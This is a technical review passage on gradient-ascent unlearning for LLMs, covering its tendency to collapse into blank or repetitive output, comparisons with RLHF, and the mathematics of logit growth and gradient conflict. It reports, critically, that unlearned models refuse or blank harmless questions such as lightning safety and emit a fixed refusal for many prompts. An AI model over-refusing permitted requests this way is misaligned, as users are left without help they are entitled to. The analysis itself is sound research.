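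The raw output in the earlier version by Yao and colleagues does not support the conclusion that random answers repaired the model's writing, although the diversity scores seem to show this. The output includes 14 answers to harmful prompts from the model trained with random answers. Ten are blank, two are a single word, and two are unrelated sentences, one of which responds to a question about whom to steal from with a remark about the size of the solar system. When the model is trained with only ascent and the KL penalty, 13 of the 14 answers are blank. A one-word answer has perfect diversity because it repeats no tokens, so a high score does not require much text.

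Yao and colleagues ran the samples in the final version through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it flagged with "I can't assist it." They disclose this in the appendix, but a reader who looks only at the tables would think that plain ascent had taught the model to refuse. In the template variant, the model itself produces the refusal. All four of its published samples consist of that sentence, including its replies to an insult and to a question about which country has the dumbest population.

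The settings also make it hard to isolate the effect of the random answers. For OPT-1.3B, the ascent weight was 0.5 and the KL weight 1 in both runs, and the random answers had a weight of 1. But the learning rate was 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> without random answers and 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> with them. A model trained with steps a tenth as large would probably keep more of its harmful answers and more of its utility even if the random answers had no effect. Yao and colleagues retuned all three weights for the template variant.

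On ordinary questions, the reward model scored the original OPT-1.3B at −3.60, the model trained with ascent at −3.84, and the model trained with ascent and random answers at −2.98, where higher is better. In the earlier version of the paper, Yao and colleagues concluded from such scores that random answers help preserve utility. In the final version, they dropped that conclusion and attributed the improvement over the original model to chance in sampling, but they kept the claim about utility in their 2024 slides.

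### The larger models

Random answers did not prevent degenerate output on OPT-2.7B or Llama 2. The table again gives results for the harmful prompts used in training.

| Model and training | Ascent weight | Harmful answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, none | – | 52.5% | 0.823 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.206 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent and random answers | 2 | 3% | 0.275 |
| Llama 2 7B, none | – | 54% | 0.355 |
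| Llama 2 7B, ascent | 0.05 | 2% | 0.953 |
| Llama 2 7B, ascent and random answers | 2 | 1% | 0.240 |

The diversity measure also fails for Llama 2 under ascent, where it gives a score of 0.953. The raw samples consist largely of the fragment "texttt", a formatting command from scientific documents, repeated without spaces. Perhaps the measure counted each unbroken string as a single item. With random answers added, most samples are blank, and one repeated character makes up more than 80 per cent of the generated text.

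Some prompts in the "harmful" test group are harmless, such as a question about how to reduce the risk of being hit by lightning. The original Llama 2 answered it with a list of precautions, while the model trained with ascent printed the repeated fragment and the model trained with random answers printed nothing. The harmful rate counts the last two outputs as successes, even though neither answers the question.

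Random answers also had mixed effects on ordinary questions. The reward score was higher with them on all three models. But on the two larger models, the answers became less like the original model's. On Llama 2 the similarity score fell from −0.69 to −1.32, compared with −0.42 for the original model against itself. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one on OPT-1.3B. The runs with random answers put 20 times as much weight on ascent for OPT-2.7B and 40 times as much for Llama 2, so the extra ascent may have caused the blanks.

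### Does it beat RLHF?

Yao and colleagues also claim that unlearning aligns a model better than RLHF in 2 per cent of the computing time. To test this, they ran OPT-1.3B through the full RLHF pipeline on PKU-SafeRLHF: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. They kept most settings at their defaults and timed everything on a single A100 processor. Gradient ascent took roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning, or about 2 per cent of the time the full pipeline took.

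Ascent with the KL penalty also had a lower harmful rate than RLHF, at 1 per cent against 4 per cent on the trained prompts and 3 per cent against 7.5 per cent on new ones. In groups of 200, that is 2 harmful answers against 8 on the trained prompts, and 6 against 15 on new ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone did much worse, at 34 per cent on the trained prompts and 38 per cent on new ones.

But the two methods produced very different text. After RLHF, answers to harmful prompts had a diversity of 0.868, slightly above the original model's, and a perplexity of 3.41, compared with 2.66 before training. After ascent, diversity was 0.118, and the output was too repetitive for a meaningful fluency score. A model that printed nothing would have a harmful rate of zero, so the harmful rate alone is not enough to show that ascent aligns a model better. The version with random answers did not clearly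 beat RLHF even on harmful rate, scoring 6 per cent on trained prompts, compared with 4 per cent for RLHF, and 7 per cent on new prompts, compared with 7.5 per cent.

Yao and colleagues claim "better alignment," but their goal was only to stop harmful output, even if nonsense replaced it. They consider unlearning to be at a disadvantage in the comparison because RLHF had access to good answers and their method did not. By that standard, the low harmful rate with a small fraction of the computation is a real achievement. However, they tuned the weights for unlearning and mostly did not tune RLHF. Elsewhere they state the claim more cautiously, and both the slides and ByteDance's notes on the code call the performance "comparable" to RLHF.

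The template variant looks better than plain ascent. It matched ascent's harmful rates, wrote readable refusals, and scored −3.26 on ordinary questions, close to RLHF's −3.21. It needs only one written sentence, so collecting preferred responses costs almost nothing. However, the model gives the same reply to everything it treats as harmful, and Yao and colleagues warn that their approach may make the model refuse normal prompts.

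The experiment also has no run that trains on the template without ascent. Such a run would show whether ascent added anything, since the arithmetic of a single step suggests that descent on a refusal accounts for most of the effect while the harmful answer is still likely. The supervised baseline cannot replace this run because it was trained on answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, not on a fixed refusal.

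Yao and colleagues suggest checking each output for nonsense and replacing any nonsensical output with the template, which would give readable refusals with less compute. This would replace the blank outputs, but the person asking about lightning would still get no help.

### Later tests of the recipe

Other researchers have since found larger losses of utility. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used the same two datasets on OPT-2.7B and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged harm. Among the existing methods tested, plain ascent usually reduced harmful answers most and had the worst utility.

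Liu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which trains a model on harmful answers and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. On Llama 2 7B, their method's harmful rate was similar to that of gradient ascent, with or without random answers, but its perplexity was about 50 times lower. That gap is far larger than any in Yao and colleagues' utility scores, which suggests that a reward model's ratings of short answers can miss serious damage.

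*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* tests the recipe on a different task, forgetting 1 per cent of the invented authors in *TOFU*. Utility fell only slightly on Llama 2 7B, from 0.62 to 0.60, and on Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, from 0.52 to 0.51. On OPT-2.7B it fell from 0.51 to 0.18, while plain gradient ascent lowered it only to 0.49.

The overlap between OPT-2.7B's answers and the correct ones fell to 0.02 for the forgotten authors and from 0.88 to 0.17 for the authors it should have remembered. A model never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.42 on them, because even a wrong answer to a biographical question shares many words with the right one. A score of 0.02 therefore suggests that OPT-2.7B had stopped writing biographical answers. Training on "I do not know" replies without ascent also hurt OPT-2.7B badly, lowering its utility to 0.37. In *TOFU*,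 the questions to forget and the questions to keep look almost identical, so a substitute answer learned for a few authors can easily spread to the rest.

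## Why the model can collapse

Cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit. As gradient descent trains the model on a preferred response, the loss approaches zero and the gradient shrinks. Gradient ascent on an unwanted response can keep raising the loss, and its gradient is largest when the response's probability is already close to zero. A run that looks successful after a few dozen steps can therefore ruin the model a few hundred steps later.

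### The gradient at each end of the loss

In the four-token example, the logit gradient **p** − **e**<sub>C</sub> for the refusal, C, starts with a length of 1.16. As C's probability approaches one, **p** approaches **e**<sub>C</sub> and the length falls to zero. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proves that, over a whole run of descent, the gradient similarly tends to zero and the loss converges to its minimum. The paper also proves that if the training responses are varied, a model with nearly the same output for every prompt cannot be at that minimum, so descent on varied data works against collapse.

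The gradient for the harmful token, A, starts with a length of 0.50. As A's probability approaches zero and some other token *j* takes nearly all the probability, the gradient approaches **e**<sub>j</sub> − **e**<sub>A</sub>, which has a length of √2, or about 1.41. Ascent is therefore almost three times as strong when A has almost no probability left as it was at the start.

A's probability also never reaches zero, because softmax gives every token a positive share. Shankar and colleagues point out that training can only displace probability to other outputs. Gradient ascent can therefore always raise the loss by lowering A's probability further. Cutting a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as cutting it from near certainty to one in a thousand. A user would notice only the second cut, which changes what the model writes. *BLADE* (2026)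 contrasts this with a loss that has a built-in stopping point, where the gradient becomes exactly zero once the model is uncertain enough.

### A gap that keeps growing

Adding descent on a refusal does not provide a stopping point. Let *a* be the weight on ascent and *b* the weight on descent. One step changes the gap between the refusal's logit and the harmful token's logit by

$$\Delta(z_C - z_A) = \eta\big[(a+b) + (a-b)(p_C - p_A)\big]$$

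When the refusal is nearly certain, *p*<sub>C</sub> is close to one and *p*<sub>A</sub> is close to zero, so the change becomes

$$\Delta(z_C - z_A) \approx \eta\big[(a+b) + (a-b)\big] = 2\eta a$$

The descent weight *b* has dropped out, so only ascent changes the gap. Ascent lowers A's logit by η*a* and raises the logit of the most likely token, C, by the same amount.

The table continues the four-token example with a step size of 1 and both weights set to 1. It compares combined ascent and descent to descent on the refusal alone.

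| Steps | Refusal probability, both | Logit gap, both | Refusal probability, descent only | Logit gap, descent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −2.5 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 17.5 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 197.5 | 0.99 | 5.8 |

With ascent and descent combined, the refusal's probability is nearly at its maximum after ten steps. The next 90 steps raise it by only 0.0003 but widen the gap by 180. Descent alone takes longer to bring the refusal's probability close to 1, but its gap grows by only 2.6 over the same 90 steps, and that growth keeps slowing.

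A smaller ascent weight delays the problem. With *a* at 0.01, the gap still grows by 0.02 a step once the refusal is certain, or by 20 every thousand steps. For any positive weight and a constant step size, the gap grows without limit unless the developer stops the run or another term in the objective counteracts the growth.

### How the damage reaches unrelated prompts

All prompts share the same weights, so widening the logit gap on one prompt also affects the others. If each prompt had its own logits, a gap of 200 would be harmless, because it would only make the model extremely certain to refuse a request for help entering the neighbour's house.

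A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, which multiplies a matrix *W* by a list of numbers **h** that the earlier layers compute from the prompt. With both weights set to 1, one step on the harmful prompt changes *W* by η(**e**<sub>C</sub> − **e**<sub>A</sub>)**h**<sup>⊤</sup>. On another prompt, whose list is **h**′, the same step changes the logits by

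$$\Delta \mathbf{z}' = \eta\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}')(\mathbf{e}_C - \mathbf{e}_A)$$

Suppose **h** has length one and its overlap with the list for "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" is only 0.05. Suppose also that the model initially refuses this question with a probability of one in a million. After 400 steps of the pair, the refusal's logit rises by 20 and its probability reaches 0.998. After 400 steps of descent alone, the logit rises by about 0.3 and the probability stays at roughly one in a million. The overlap is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how far training pushes the harmful prompt.

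This simplified model would end up refusing everything, but real models often end up writing nonsense. They probably do so because training on the refusal offsets ascent only at the first token where the refusal differs from the lock-picking guide, and most of the guide's other tokens are ordinary words that the model needs in all kinds of text.

A retain term can resist the growth, because damage to the retained answers makes their gradient larger again, which may eventually balance the ascent. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that gradient difference settled in this way on two smaller Llama 3 models but destroyed the 8-billion-parameter model's utility. The balance also depends on how closely the forget and retain data are related. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) show in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that when the two are statistically dependent,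 combined ascent and descent can move a model further from one trained without the forget set.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) gives some of the clearest figures on how far a retain term helps. Ji, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of *TOFU*'s invented authors, for up to ten passes through the forget set, and reported results from the pass with the best forgetting. At their batch size of 32, ten passes take about 12, 62 and 125 steps respectively. Utility was 0.62 before unlearning.

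| Training | Utility, 1% forgotten | Utility, 5% forgotten | Utility, 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent alone | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Ascent and cross-entropy on the retain set | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ascent and a KL penalty | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The retain terms made almost no difference in the short runs. In the longest runs, they made the failure less severe but did not prevent it. Larger forget sets also contain more content to remove, so the table cannot separate the effects of extra steps and extra content.

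In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to forget passages from the Harry Potter books. Ascent alone raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.8 to 48.1 and cut its average accuracy on six standard benchmarks from 67 to 36 per cent. Adding cross-entropy on ordinary web text kept perplexity down to 15.8 and accuracy up at 58 per cent. This was a large improvement, but the model was still badly damaged. Ji and colleagues attribute the damage to the small size of retain sets, which cannot represent everything a model knows. They found that the loss on retain data left out of training rose as unlearning went on.

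### Growing weights and gradients

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran et al., 2025) traces the growing gap back into the network by analysing gradient ascent on a multilayer perceptron, a simple stack of layers like the feedforward blocks that make up much of a language model.

Their argument starts with the margin *m*, the largest amount by which any other token's logit exceeds the target's. For a vocabulary of *K* tokens, the loss on the target satisfies

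$$m \le L \le \log(1 + K e^m)$$

The loss can therefore become very large only if the margin does too. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with a loss of 60 must have a logit at least 49 below that of some other token. The loss in Yao and colleagues' run passed 60 after about 200 batches. If the loss grows without bound, the logits must also grow without bound.

The logits are the product of the final layer's weights *W* and the activations **h** that enter it, so

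$$\|\mathbf{z}\| \le \|W\|\,\|\mathbf{h}\|$$

The weights must grow without bound if the activations are bounded. If the activations are unbounded, the gradients grow without bound instead, because the gradient for the final layer's weights is the product of the activations and the logit gradient, which does not shrink under ascent.

A further theorem shows that the problem extends to earlier layers. Backpropagation, which calculates the gradients, multiplies the signal by each layer's weights as the signal travels back through the network, so large weights in the final layer enlarge the gradients in the layers before it. This result needs extra assumptions, including that the signal does not vanish along the way.

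The theorems describe what happens if the loss diverges under gradient ascent alone, so they do not prove that gradient difference must diverge. They also fit some training set-ups poorly. Most language models normalize the activations before the final layer, and if that normalization and the final layer stay frozen during training, the logits cannot grow without limit. The limit may still be far too high to protect the model.

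Garg and colleagues therefore also measured what happens under gradient difference. They used LoRA to train Phi-1.5B for 1,000 steps to forget 10 per cent of the authors in *TOFU*. The size of the gradients rose to about 100,000. In the feedforward layers, the norms they tracked reached 280 times their starting value, or 245 times with a method that starts the LoRA weights in directions important to the forget set. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, were much more stable, although their gradients also grew, from about 15 to 850. The growth was greatest in the deeper layers.

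These measurements show that the retain term did not prevent the growth in this set-up, but the outcome varied in the same paper's tests of GPT-Neo 1.3B. When gradient difference updated all of that model's weights, its perplexity improved slightly, from 11.5 to 10.8. With LoRA, it rose to 31.8.

### Putting a limit on the adapter

LoRA normally adds the product of two small matrices, *AB*<sup>⊤</sup>, to a frozen weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>. Garg and colleagues pass every entry of that product through a bounded function first:

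$$W = W_0 + \sin(\omega A B^\top)$$

They set ω to 100 and apply the sine function only in the feedforward layers. The adapter can then change any weight by at most 1. When an entry reaches the top of the sine wave, pushing *AB*<sup>⊤</sup> further brings the entry back down, so gradient ascent cannot push the entry any higher. Applying the same function to the full weight matrix would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, so the repair needs an adapter.

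With the sine function, gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. Garg and colleagues also tried other functions on the same task. The table below is based on theirs and adds the result for ordinary LoRA from their main comparison. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one never trained on the forgotten authors, so a value near one means the test detects no difference between them. Utility before unlearning was 0.52.

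| Function on the adapter | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.28 |
| ReLU, which has no upper limit | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Clipping at ±1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Sine | 0.943 | 0.52 |

The smooth bounded functions all kept utility close to its original level, which supports the diagnosis. Clipping also imposes a limit but lost a third of the utility, so a limit alone is not enough. Garg and colleagues attribute this loss to the abrupt change in the gradient at the edge of the clipping range. A limit doesn't explain the forgetting either, because sigmoid and tanh are also bounded but scored far below sine. Sine probably scored higher because it turns a product of small matrices into a much richer matrix, which gives the adapter more freedom to change the model.

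The headline score of 0.943 is also atypical. Forget quality averaged 0.722 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.021, which puts the headline score about ten standard deviations above the average. Garg and colleagues describe the gain as three orders of magnitude over the strongest earlier method, but their comparison includes an earlier method that reached 0.786 with ordinary LoRA and no loss of utility. That method avoids raw gradient ascent by making the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

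Some of the paper's other figures conflict. Tanh scores 0.342 in one table and 0.024 in another. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, forget quality is 0.85 to 0.92 in the text but 0.42 to 0.48 in the table. The experiments consistently indicate that bounded adapters stabilize training, but exactly how much they improve forgetting is uncertain.

### Penalized samples in reinforcement learning

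Reinforcement learning also makes some responses less likely, and it can fail in a similar way. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, training pushes each correct answer up three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong answer down. For the wrong answers, the update is weighted gradient ascent on their cross-entropy loss.

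GRPO has a safeguard that raw ascent lacks. For every token, it computes the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. In the standard version, a token in a wrong answer stops contributing once ρ falls below 0.8. This rarely matters when the answers are fresh, but it matters much more when training reuses old answers to save time, because the model keeps moving away from the version that wrote them.

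Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested training a model on the same set of answers for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four or so. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the standard limits on ρ (0.8–1.2) kept training stable but blocked many useful updates, and accuracy levelled off early. When the range was widened to 0–5, the model improved quickly at first, then collapsed midway through training. With the lower limit at zero, nothing stopped training from repeatedly lowering the probability of the same wrong answers.

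To find the updates responsible, Tian and colleagues marked every wrong-answer token whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. They called these trigger tokens. They then repeated the run, leaving out different parts of the wrong answers that contained a trigger token.

| Tokens left out of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| The trigger tokens only | Collapse |
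| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

The main problem came from the tokens that followed the extremely unlikely ones. GRPO multiplies each token's update by its ratio ρ, so a trigger token with a tiny ratio receives almost no update, but the tokens after it can still receive a full one. Suppose the first word of a wrong answer has become 10,000 times less likely, but the second word still follows it with the same probability as before. The second word's ratio is one, so GRPO keeps pushing it down at full strength, in a context that the model would now almost never produce.

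Tian and colleagues prove that this mismatch can become arbitrarily large even when every later token's own ratio looks normal. The proof doesn't show that the mismatch causes collapse, so the masking experiment is the stronger evidence. They ran that experiment on one model, with unusually old data and deliberately loose limits. When they trained on fresh answers with the same loose limits, no trigger tokens appeared.

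The finished method leaves out the whole wrong answer once a trigger appears. Across five models, this removed an average of 0.2 to 4 per cent of tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 48.0 per cent accuracy on mathematics tests, compared with 47.3 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 41.8 per cent for GRPO with old data and standard limits. On Qwen3-8B, however, it scored 48.2 per cent, below ordinary GRPO's 50.3 per cent.

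The finding probably also applies to unlearning, although Tian and colleagues did not test this. Once the opening of the lock-picking guide has become very unlikely, ascent keeps training on the rest of the guide, which follows text the model would no longer write. Raw ascent is also riskier than GRPO because it has no ratio to weaken the push on the unlikely tokens themselves.

### Signs of collapse

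No study has followed a single run through every stage, but the evidence from several suggests the following order.

1. **Training measurements drift.** In Tian and colleagues' runs, the average ratio on penalized tokens dropped sharply before the collapse, while in stable runs it stayed close to one. In unlearning, Ji and colleagues saw the forget loss diverge under ascent with a KL penalty, and Garg and colleagues saw gradients climb by orders of magnitude.
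2. **Errors spread to prompts outside the retain set.** Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model had to forget a document about Isaac Newton. After five passes, it declined to say when Newton was born, as intended, but it also declined to answer the same question about Geoffrey Hinton. It still answered correctly about Aristotle, who was in the retain set.
3. **Utility drops suddenly.** *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) tracked what a model still knew about the retained part of a benchmark built from books. Under ascent, its score fell to near zero after a particular number of steps, so a check made shortly beforehand would have given little warning.
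4. **Sentences break down into repetition.** After ten passes, the model in Ji and colleagues' example began its answer about Aristotle correctly and then repeated the word "Christmas" without stopping. The word came from the answer it was supposed to forget, since Newton was born on Christmas Day. It did the same for Newton and Hinton.
5. **The output goes blank.** Yao and colleagues' model reached this point on harmful prompts after about 1,000 batches of ascent.

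Developers can miss the later signs if they measure only forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a model that repeated words such as "always" after ascent, yet its scores on the forget set were close to zero, which would count as nearly perfect unlearning. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore measures repetition separately. Because varied text can still be useless, it also uses another model to compare the unlearned model's answers with the original model's, without labeling which is which.

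Multiple-choice tests can mislead in the same way. Gu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to questions about the forgotten material, and models trained with ascent-based methods often chose it, which could be mistaken for awareness of the gap in their knowledge. Some chose it about as often when it instead read "I like the weather in California." The rate fell toward chance when Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, because the models had been choosing by position.

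## How useful abilities are lost short of collapse

A model can lose useful abilities while still writing fluent sentences. This damage can begin with the first training step, whereas the unbounded growth that causes collapse builds up over many steps. Gradient ascent on the forget set changes weights that ordinary answers also use, so the extent of the damage depends largely on how much the forget and retain sets rely on the same weights.

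### The dot product of the two gradients

Write **g**<sub>f</sub> for the gradient of the forget loss, **g**<sub>r</sub> for the gradient of the retain loss, and κ for their dot product:

$$\kappa = \mathbf{g}_f \cdot \mathbf{g}_r$$

A small change Δθ in the weights changes the retain loss by roughly **g**<sub>r</sub> · Δθ. One step of ascent on the forget set is Δθ = η**g**<sub>f</sub>, so

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,\kappa$$

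When κ is positive, making the unwanted responses less likely also makes the retained answers less likely; when κ is negative, it makes them more likely. A step of descent on the retain set changes the forget loss by −ηκ, so when κ is positive, training on the retained answers makes the unwanted responses more likely again.

Suppose the retain set includes a question about how to replace the lock on your own front door. The answer shares vocabulary and a step-by-step format with the lock-picking guide, so κ is probably positive for this pair. For the question about the planet closest to the Sun, κ is probably near zero.

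A combined step with weight *a* on ascent and *c* on retention gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{forget}} \approx \eta\,(a\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2 - c\,\kappa), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,(a\,\kappa - c\|\mathbf{g}_r\|^2)$$

For a positive κ, the forget loss rises and the retain loss falls only if

$$\frac{\kappa}{\|\mathbf{g}_r\|^2} < \frac{c}{a} < \frac{\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2}{\kappa}$$

If both gradients have length one and κ is 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 works. If κ is 0.9, the ratio must be between 0.9 and 1.11. Fixed weights that work at the start of a run can therefore fail later if the gradients become more alike.

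*How Hard Can It Be?* works out the least damage that any small step could do. It requires the forget loss to rise by at least *Q*, limits the length of the step to *R*, and finds the step that is best for the retain loss. If κ is at or below −*Q*‖**g**<sub>r</sub>‖/*R*, plain descent on the retain set already meets the forgetting target. Above that value, the minimum cost of forgetting, meaning the smallest possible change in the retain loss, is

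$$F^* = \frac{\kappa\,Q}{\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2} - \|\mathbf{g}_{r\perp}\|\sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2}}$$

where **g**<sub>r⊥</sub> is the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. The first term is the price of moving far enough along the forget gradient. The second is what the model can win back by using the rest of the step to improve the retained answers. The table gives the cost when both gradients have length one, *R* is 1 and *Q* is 0.5, which is half the largest rise in forget loss that such a step could achieve.

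| Dot product κ | Smallest possible change in retain loss |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.50 |

For gradients of fixed length, the damage to the retained answers never falls as κ rises. Damage is sometimes avoidable even when the dot product is positive. Plain ascent harms the retained answers whenever κ is above zero, but in this example a better step can avoid harm until κ passes 0.87. The result covers only one small step, so a series of steps might avoid damage that no single step can.

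The paper's image experiments varied the forget set from pictures of a single class to a random mixture of all classes. The estimated dot product rose almost linearly with the share of mixed images (correlation about 0.99). Gradient difference improved both losses when the forget set came from one class, but most standard methods could not improve both when three-quarters of the set was mixed. The dot product also grew during a run of 25 passes, so each further gain in forgetting tended to reduce useful abilities more than the last.

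The paper used Llama 2 7B on a version of the invented-author task in which the retain set could include paraphrases of the forget data. Adding them raised the average dot product from 0.00040 to 0.00061. In the main comparison, gradient difference was the only existing method that improved both losses, and one variant of the paper's method improved them more.

Other methods try to remove the conflict between forgetting and retention. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, for example, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drop the weak directions of the combined gradient, where the two goals tend to oppose each other.

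### How shared evidence defeats ascent

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that gradient ascent often fails because it treats the forget and retain sets as independent. They measure success against a model retrained without the forget set.

They begin with forget sets chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any new data. For a random forget set *F*, the chance that its accuracy on *F* differs from its general accuracy by ε or more is at most

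$$2\exp(-2|F|\varepsilon^2)$$

With 500 forgotten images, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points is below one in 10,000. If a retrained classifier would be right about 90 per cent of new images, ascent that drives accuracy on the forgotten images to zero has moved the classifier away from the target. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues add that such ascent must also harm accuracy on new images. The inequality does not prove this, because a flexible network could in principle learn to fail on only those 500 images.

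Their next case is logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight. In the simplest version, every example supports the same conclusion about a single weight *w*. With an exponential loss and a penalty of strength λ that keeps the weight small, the original training minimizes

$$e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

Retraining without the forget set minimizes exactly the same function, because the remaining examples carry the same evidence. If λ is 0.01, both give a weight of 3.39, and the original model is already ideal. Combined ascent and descent instead minimizes

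$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The first two terms cancel, the penalty pulls the weight to zero, and the classifier no longer favours either label. The training has removed what the classifier learned from the retained examples as well as the forgotten ones.

The same thing happens less completely when there are many weights. Suppose a dataset has 900 examples to keep and 100 to forget, and one weight depends on 100 of the examples to keep and 5 of those to forget. With λ at 0.01, the formulas give 1.78 for the original weight, 1.81 after retraining and 1.44 after ascent plus descent. Retraining raises the weight slightly because the examples it depends on make up a larger share of the smaller dataset. Ascent plus descent lowers it, leaving it about ten times as far from the retrained value as it started. Stopping early only limits the harm, because every step moves the weight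 further from the retrained value.

This reversal occurs only when forget examples are neither too rare nor too common among the examples that affect the weight. In this dataset, the range is about 1 to 11 forget examples per 100 retained ones. The main text gives only the upper limit, but the proof also uses the lower one. Above the upper limit, the ideal weight is lower than the original, so ascent first moves toward it and then overshoots.

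Later fine-tuning on the retain set cannot always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small non-linear classifier with four identical examples at one point, two of which must be forgotten. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the other two, as if all four had disappeared. Training then leads to a decision boundary that misclassifies the two remaining examples, at a local minimum that fine-tuning may not escape. Changing the ratio of ascent to descent fixes this case, but they show how to build a similar one for any fixed ratio.

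### The image experiments

To test real networks, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, and tried to remove nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. For each setting of each method, they compared the spread of predictions from 100 unlearned models with that from 100 retrained ones.

Most gradient ascent runs, with or without descent on the retain set, either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. The hardest images to forget were those with the strongest common influence on the classifier's predictions, and for one set of these images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For another set, some runs that combined ascent and descent made progress without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much computation as full retraining to remove 0.2 per cent of the data.

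Some runs seemed to forget ten random images safely. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this apparent success the "Ascent Forgets Illusion" because it depended on choosing the right learning rate and stopping point. They tried 35 combinations for plain ascent and could identify the good ones only by comparing them with retrained models, which a developer who needs unlearning would not have.

These findings apply only partly to unlearning harmful behaviour, where the aim is to change the model's responses, not to match a retrained model. A high forget loss is therefore not a failure in itself, and a developer can check whether the model refuses without needing a retrained model for comparison.

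Cancelling shared evidence matters whatever the goal. If the lock-picking guide and the advice on replacing a lock support the same weights, ascent on the guide also weakens the model's ability to give the advice. But harmful examples usually come from a narrow range of prompts. This makes them more like the over-represented case in logistic regression, where ascent starts in the right direction and the danger is that it goes too far.

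### When combined updates stall or diverge

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) propose an explanation for why some models barely change under combined ascent and descent. They assume that the trained model fits every example so well that each example's gradient is zero. Near that point, each example's loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, and a matrix called the Hessian describes how sharply it curves in each direction.

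The simplest case has only one direction. Suppose the forget and retain losses both curve by *h* along it, and *d* is the model's distance from the trained optimum. With a weight of *a* on ascent and 1 − *a* on retention, each step gives

$$d_{k+1} = \big[1 - \eta h(1 - 2a)\big]\,d_k$$

Small steps bring the model back to where it started if *a* is below one half, but if *a* is above one half, the model moves away and both losses rise together. No choice of *a* raises the forget loss alone. But if the two losses curve along separate directions, the model can move away along the forget direction while descent holds it in place along the other.

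Coherence measures how far the examples' losses curve in the same directions. For a single dataset with Hessians *H*<sub>i</sub>, the definition is

$$S_{ij} = \big\|H_i^{1/2}H_j^{1/2}\big\|_F, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is a matrix's largest eigenvalue and ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If each of *n* losses curves equally along one direction, σ is 1 when those directions are all at right angles and *n* when they coincide. For unlearning, Chang and Khanna pair every retain example with every forget example, replace each *H*<sub>i</sub> with a weighted average of the pair's Hessians, and calculate σ over the pairs.

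Their main theorem says that the combined update diverges, meaning that it leaves the old optimum for good, if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\eta\left[(1-a)\,n_f\sqrt{\frac{n_r}{B}-1} + a\,n_r\sqrt{\frac{n_f}{B}-1}\right]}$$

Here *D* is the average of all the paired Hessians, *n*<sub>r</sub> and *n*<sub>f</sub> are the sizes of the two sets, and *B* is the batch size. The movement occurs because ascent and descent do not cancel exactly in small random batches. High coherence raises the threshold, so the model tends to stall. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers the threshold.

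Chang and Khanna count divergence from a model's old optimum as successful unlearning. A model can also leave that optimum by losing everything it knew, and the theorem does not distinguish this from successful unlearning.

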